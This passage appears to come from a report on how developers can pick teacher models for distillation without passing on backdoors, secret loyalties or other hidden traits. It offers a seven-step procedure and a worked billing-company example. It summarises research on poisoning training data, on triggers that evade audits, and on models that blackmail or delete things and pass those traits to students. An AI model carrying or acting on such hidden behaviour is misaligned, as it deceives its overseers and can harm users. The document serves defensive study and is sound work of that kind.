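Suppose doing without any teacher costs an extra $50,000 and s is 20%. Refusing the teacher saves money only if t is above the figure in the last column. All the inputs are invented.

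| Loss if the behaviour is used | Chance that the audit misses it | Refuse if tampering is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 50% | 25% |
| $2 million | 10% | Never |
| $50 million | 50% | 1% |
| $50 million | 10% | 5% |

The formula has limits, because nobody should knowingly use a tampered teacher, whatever result it gives, and some of the loss would fall on other people. Its factors also aren't independent, since a behaviour that passes weakly to the student is harder for an audit to find.

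Nobody has measured t. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 trained on, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. NCSC-NZ says that attackers are already poisoning training data. Both reports are evidence that tampering happens, but neither gives a rate.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that anyone who wants to install a secret loyalty will probably wait until AI can automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to its successors. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* predicts that poisoning will become potentially catastrophic at about the same point. This reasoning concerns attackers who want political power, whereas a thief who wants access to clinics' payments has no reason to wait.

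The value of m depends on the attacker's skill. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to install a backdoor with a fixed trigger, while their secret loyalty took much longer to train. Scanners are best at detecting fixed-trigger backdoors, which are also easier to install, so records matter more against a skilled attacker.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is more hopeful about audits, because few people are plausible beneficiaries. It counts about 25 high-priority people, or 500 to 2,000 if insiders at AI companies are included. Testing 25 names under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations each, would take an affordable 25,000 conversations. But Lamerton and Roger's static tests rarely exposed the loyalty even when the auditor knew the beneficiary's name, and a list of politicians and executives wouldn't help against ordinary fraud.

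With t and m this uncertain, relying on one approach is hard to justify. Draganov and colleagues also recommend combining provenance with audits of the data and the finished model.

### A procedure in seven steps

The procedure below uses all three approaches and asks for more evidence as the possible harm grows.

| Step | A finding behind it | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the harm | Students of a deletion-prone teacher destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes (Dang and colleagues) | How much harm is acceptable |
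| 2. Establish the teacher's relation to the student | A preference passed to 97% of students with the same base and 19% of the least related (Tang and colleagues) | How distant is distant enough |
| 3. Grade the history | Reading data exposed poison that questioning missed (Lamerton and Roger) | The minimum grade for each use |
| 4. Choose the channel and prompts | A backdoor passed mostly through probabilities (Mansurov and colleagues) | Whether better quality justifies using logits |
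| 5. Compare with a second teacher | Changing only the answers removed two traits (Google DeepMind) | How many teachers and training runs to pay for |
| 6. Audit the student | A trigger can work in one position and fail in another (Sumit and colleagues) | When to stop testing |
| 7. Keep a record for retraining | Deleting answers left traits that replacing them removed (Google DeepMind) | What would justify retraining |

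Steps 1 and 3 rest mostly on judgement. The findings show that harm and history matter, but no experiment has tested whether requiring a minimum grade of documentation leads to safer students. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole either.

### Harm, relation and history

The developer should write down the worst thing the student could do, who would notice, and whether anyone could undo it. The developer can often reduce the potential harm before picking a teacher, for example by running the student in an isolated environment with no access to live systems.

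Next, the developer should check published records and, where possible, compare weights to find out whether the teacher and student are related. If they are, a student from another family is usually safer. Blank and colleagues tested this by training Qwen and OLMo on each other's number lists. When the teacher was a Qwen model that preferred cats, the OLMo student named cats in 1.7% of answers, compared with 1.5% before training. When the roles were reversed, the Qwen student named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before training. Preferences for dogs and tigers didn't clearly transfer either.

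A different base model doesn't stop every trait, though. Blackmailing behaviour passed from Gemma to Nemotron, and the hidden preferences in Phantom Transfer passed across several model families. Favourite animals are also an easy case. According to Nature Asia, the researchers who discovered subliminal learning acknowledge that the traits they tested were simplistic and that more complex ones need further study.

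The grades in the next table are a proposal, and so are the uses attached to them.

| Grade | What the developer has | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An anonymous copy or an unofficial reseller | None, if the original is available |
| 1 | A file or API from a named developer, with little about its data | A student whose work people check |
| 2 | Data and code to inspect, and a list of known ancestors | A student whose mistakes are costly but reversible |
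| 3 | Independently checked training updates as well | A student that could do serious harm unsupervised |

A matching hash can't reveal changes made before publication, as NCSC-NZ also points out, so it doesn't raise a teacher above grade 1.

### Choosing the channel and the prompts

Training on the teacher's generated text is the safer default, but it only protects against behaviour that leaves little trace in that text, such as a backdoor with a rare trigger. Inflated test scores, hidden advertisements and risky imports can all pass to the student through text.

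On-policy distillation needs particular care, because the teacher scores the student's own answers. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used it to make clean students safer, with a teacher that had both safety training and a backdoor. At a poisoning rate of only 3%, the attack succeeded in the student up to 70% of the time. More passes through the data could make it succeed often even at low poisoning rates. Developers should therefore stop training once the student stops improving on their own tests.

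A developer's own prompts are better than collected ones, because an attacker can't plant a trigger in them. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to isolate outside data and scan it before use. Narrow prompts also leave less room for attitudes to appear in the teacher's outputs. But private prompts aren't a complete defence, because the backdoors De Muri and colleagues designed could pass to the student even on datasets the attacker hadn't anticipated.

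### Training a second student for comparison

To find out what a teacher contributed, a developer can train two students on answers from different teachers, keeping the starting weights, prompts and training settings the same. A third student trained without either teacher, for example on its own successful attempts at the same tasks, makes the comparison easier to interpret.

| Student of teacher A | Student of teacher B | Student with no outside teacher | Likely source of the behaviour |
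|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Teacher A's answers |
| Yes | Yes | No | Both teachers, perhaps through a shared ancestor |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The prompts or the student's base model |
| No | No | No | None found, or the tests didn't bring it out |

The third student matters because a trait may have little to do with either teacher. The trait can come from the prompts, as negative emotion seemed to in Google DeepMind's study, or from poisoned examples, which gave Llama and Gemma students a backdoor without any teacher.

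Several publications, including *AI Integrity* and *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, recommend using models from more than one developer to check each other. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explains that one attacker is unlikely to get into every major AI company, so two companies' models probably won't share a secret loyalty. It adds that this may not hold for ordinary misalignment, because all companies could fail at the same hard problem.

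A shared ancestor also undermines the comparison. Suppose each of two teachers has a 2% chance of carrying a hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both teachers have one is 0.04%. If half of each teacher's risk comes from the same ancestor, that chance is about 1%, 25 times as high.

Such overlaps are common. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Qwen models directly influenced the training of 167 of the models and datasets in their graph, Llama models 157 and DeepSeek models 81. Some links may also be secret. US agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If the agencies are right, a Chinese open-weight teacher and an American closed one could share ancestors that neither developer has declared.

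One training run per teacher isn't enough, because results can vary widely between runs, as they did in the deletion experiment. Shen and colleagues spent $1,300 to specialise a model to one codebase. At that price, three runs for each of three students would cost at most $11,700, since runs can share training data. NCSC-NZ warns that comparing several models may be impractical for low-risk uses, but a small company could afford this.

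### Auditing the student

A developer with access to both the teacher and the student should test them on the same inputs. In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, Llama teachers had learned to refuse requests that ended in a two-letter trigger, but they also refused 71% of requests that ended in some other two-letter string. Their students refused 97% of requests with the real trigger and only 6% with the others. An auditor who tried random strings would probably have noticed the teachers' strange behaviour at once, but could easily have missed the students'.

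An audit of a small trial run can also mislead. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) recommends testing for traits at the data scale the developer intends to use. The student's size matters too. When Draganov and colleagues tried to pass on a liking for 30 public figures, more attempts worked in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma student than in smaller ones.

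If the student is trained with LoRA, the developer can also inspect the weight update. Amjith and colleagues compare the update with directions that represent words in the base model, and can identify a subliminally acquired trait without seeing the distillation data. They tested simple traits, so it isn't clear whether their method would expose a loyalty.

The teacher shouldn't grade the student, and neither should a closely related model, which might share any flaw the teacher has. Someone could also have tampered with the grader. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier.

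Finally, the audit should check for safeguards that the student did not pick up from the teacher. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that people who copy a model's abilities may not copy its safety measures. The brief is about malicious copying, but an honest developer's student can also lack the teacher's safeguards.

### Keeping the means to retrain

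If researchers later find a backdoor in the teacher, the developer will need to know which students are affected and be able to rebuild them. For that it should keep:

- the student's starting weights, with their hash
- every prompt and answer, labelled with the exact model that wrote it, the date and any system prompt
- the filters, training code and settings
- a list of where each student is in use and what it has produced

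Banerjee and Aarne say the label on each answer is critical, because without it a developer can't tell which examples carry a risk of subliminal learning. NCSC-NZ recommends a register of approved model versions and a plan for incidents.

This takes very little storage. A set of 8,000 examples of 20,000 tokens each contains 160 million tokens, or roughly 640 megabytes of text. A log of the weights at every training step would be far larger, and Banerjee and Aarne expect it would cause storage problems.

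When a teacher turns out to be compromised, the developer should go back to the saved starting weights, replace the teacher's answers with another model's, and train again. Training the flawed student further is riskier. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine unlearning, points out that a model can stop reproducing unwanted training data while keeping the abilities it gained from that data. Similarly, a student given further training might pass a test for the known behaviour but keep a related one.

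Replacing a teacher is practical if the recipe for generating the data is still available. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Ai2 rebuilt three existing recipes for mathematics and code data for Olmo 3, using Qwen models as the new teachers. Qwen replaced Llama in at least two of them.

Retraining doesn't repair what the old student has already done. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, companies have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell safe code from poisoned code. A coding assistant should therefore label every change it makes, so that people can find and review its work later.

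### The billing company's three teachers

The billing company's assistant could write a code change that misdirects patients' payments. To limit the harm, the company runs the assistant in an isolated environment, gives it no passwords for live systems, and has a programmer approve every change. The table applies the next steps to the three candidates.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Documented model |
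|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the chosen student? | Probably not, but outsiders can't check | Yes, same family | Apparently not by weights, and the company can test this |
| History grade | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Channel | Text | Text, although logits are available | Text |
| Main problem | Private code would leave the company, and the terms may forbid training | Unknown data and a higher risk of subliminal transfer | May be a weaker programmer |
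| Decision | Don't use | Use for comparison | Try first |

Choosing the closed model is hard to justify given its legal and privacy problems, since two other candidates are available. The documented model is the first choice because the company can read its training data and its weights are probably unrelated to the student's.

The company then trains one student from each of the two remaining teachers and one with no outside teacher, and tests all three on recent changes to its own code. Suppose the documented teacher's student solves 61% of 500 tasks and the open-weight teacher's student solves 66%. If the company treats the two results as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −1 to 11 points. The gain could be due to chance, so the company shouldn't accept a less documented teacher to get it.

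If a larger test confirmed the gain, the open-weight teacher would become a reasonable choice, because a programmer still checks every change. The company should then pick a student from a different model family than the teacher and train it only on the teacher's text, which doesn't require the two models to share a vocabulary.

Before release, the company audits the chosen student using prompts that contain the names of its own customers and suppliers, and looks for careless deletion, insecure code and unfamiliar libraries. The company would rule out the open-weight teacher if a problem appeared only in that teacher's student, and would re-examine its prompts if the problem appeared in all three students.

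### If the assistant guarded payment credentials

Suppose instead that the company wants the assistant to approve changes to the program that stores clinics' payment credentials, with no person checking. The student and teachers are the same, but several answers change.

| | Assistant with human review | Assistant that approves security code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Worst likely harm | A bad change that a programmer has to catch | Stolen credentials before anyone notices |
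| Minimum history grade | 1 | 3 |
| Logit distillation | Possible if the gain is large | No |
| Second teacher | Worth the cost | Essential, with no known shared ancestor |
| Clean audit | Enough, together with review | Not enough |
| Decision | Distil from the documented model | Don't use a distilled student alone |

No strong coding teacher is known to have a grade 3 history, so the documented model fails here as well. More testing wouldn't make up for this. The company would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the assistant approves a dangerous change less than once in 10,000 times. Even then, the tests wouldn't show how the assistant responds to a trigger that they didn't contain.

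The company's best option is to change the assistant's job, for example by having it comment on security code while a person keeps the power to approve it. A model from another developer could also review the changes, which would help if the two models don't share a flaw. The advice on the student's base model and on record-keeping is the same in both cases.

### What refusing a teacher costs

Reinforcement learning is the main alternative to an outside teacher for a coding agent. If Shen and colleagues are right that it costs 26 times as much for similar performance, their $2,000 project would have cost about $52,000, plus the staff to run it. That could be too much for an internal tool, but it is much less than the possible loss from stolen payment credentials.

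A developer can also train the student on its own answers, but this may leave it less safe than learning from a stronger teacher would. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compared teachers for a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model being trained to resist harmful requests. On all four safety tests, students of DeepSeek-V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model resisted attacks much better than a student trained on its own answers. That student was only slightly safer than the original model, and it kept less of the model's usefulness than students of the strongest teachers did. Rejecting those teachers because of their unknown histories would have left the model with a known weakness to attacks in order to avoid flaws it might have picked up from them.

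In other cases the teacher adds little. CTGT's self-taught model did as well on financial tasks as the one DeepSeek taught. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that random controls often matched or exceeded the accuracy gains credited to distillation, while students picked up the teacher's errors disproportionately. So if the student with no outside teacher in step 5 does as well as the others on the company's own tasks, the company can refuse every teacher and lose almost nothing.
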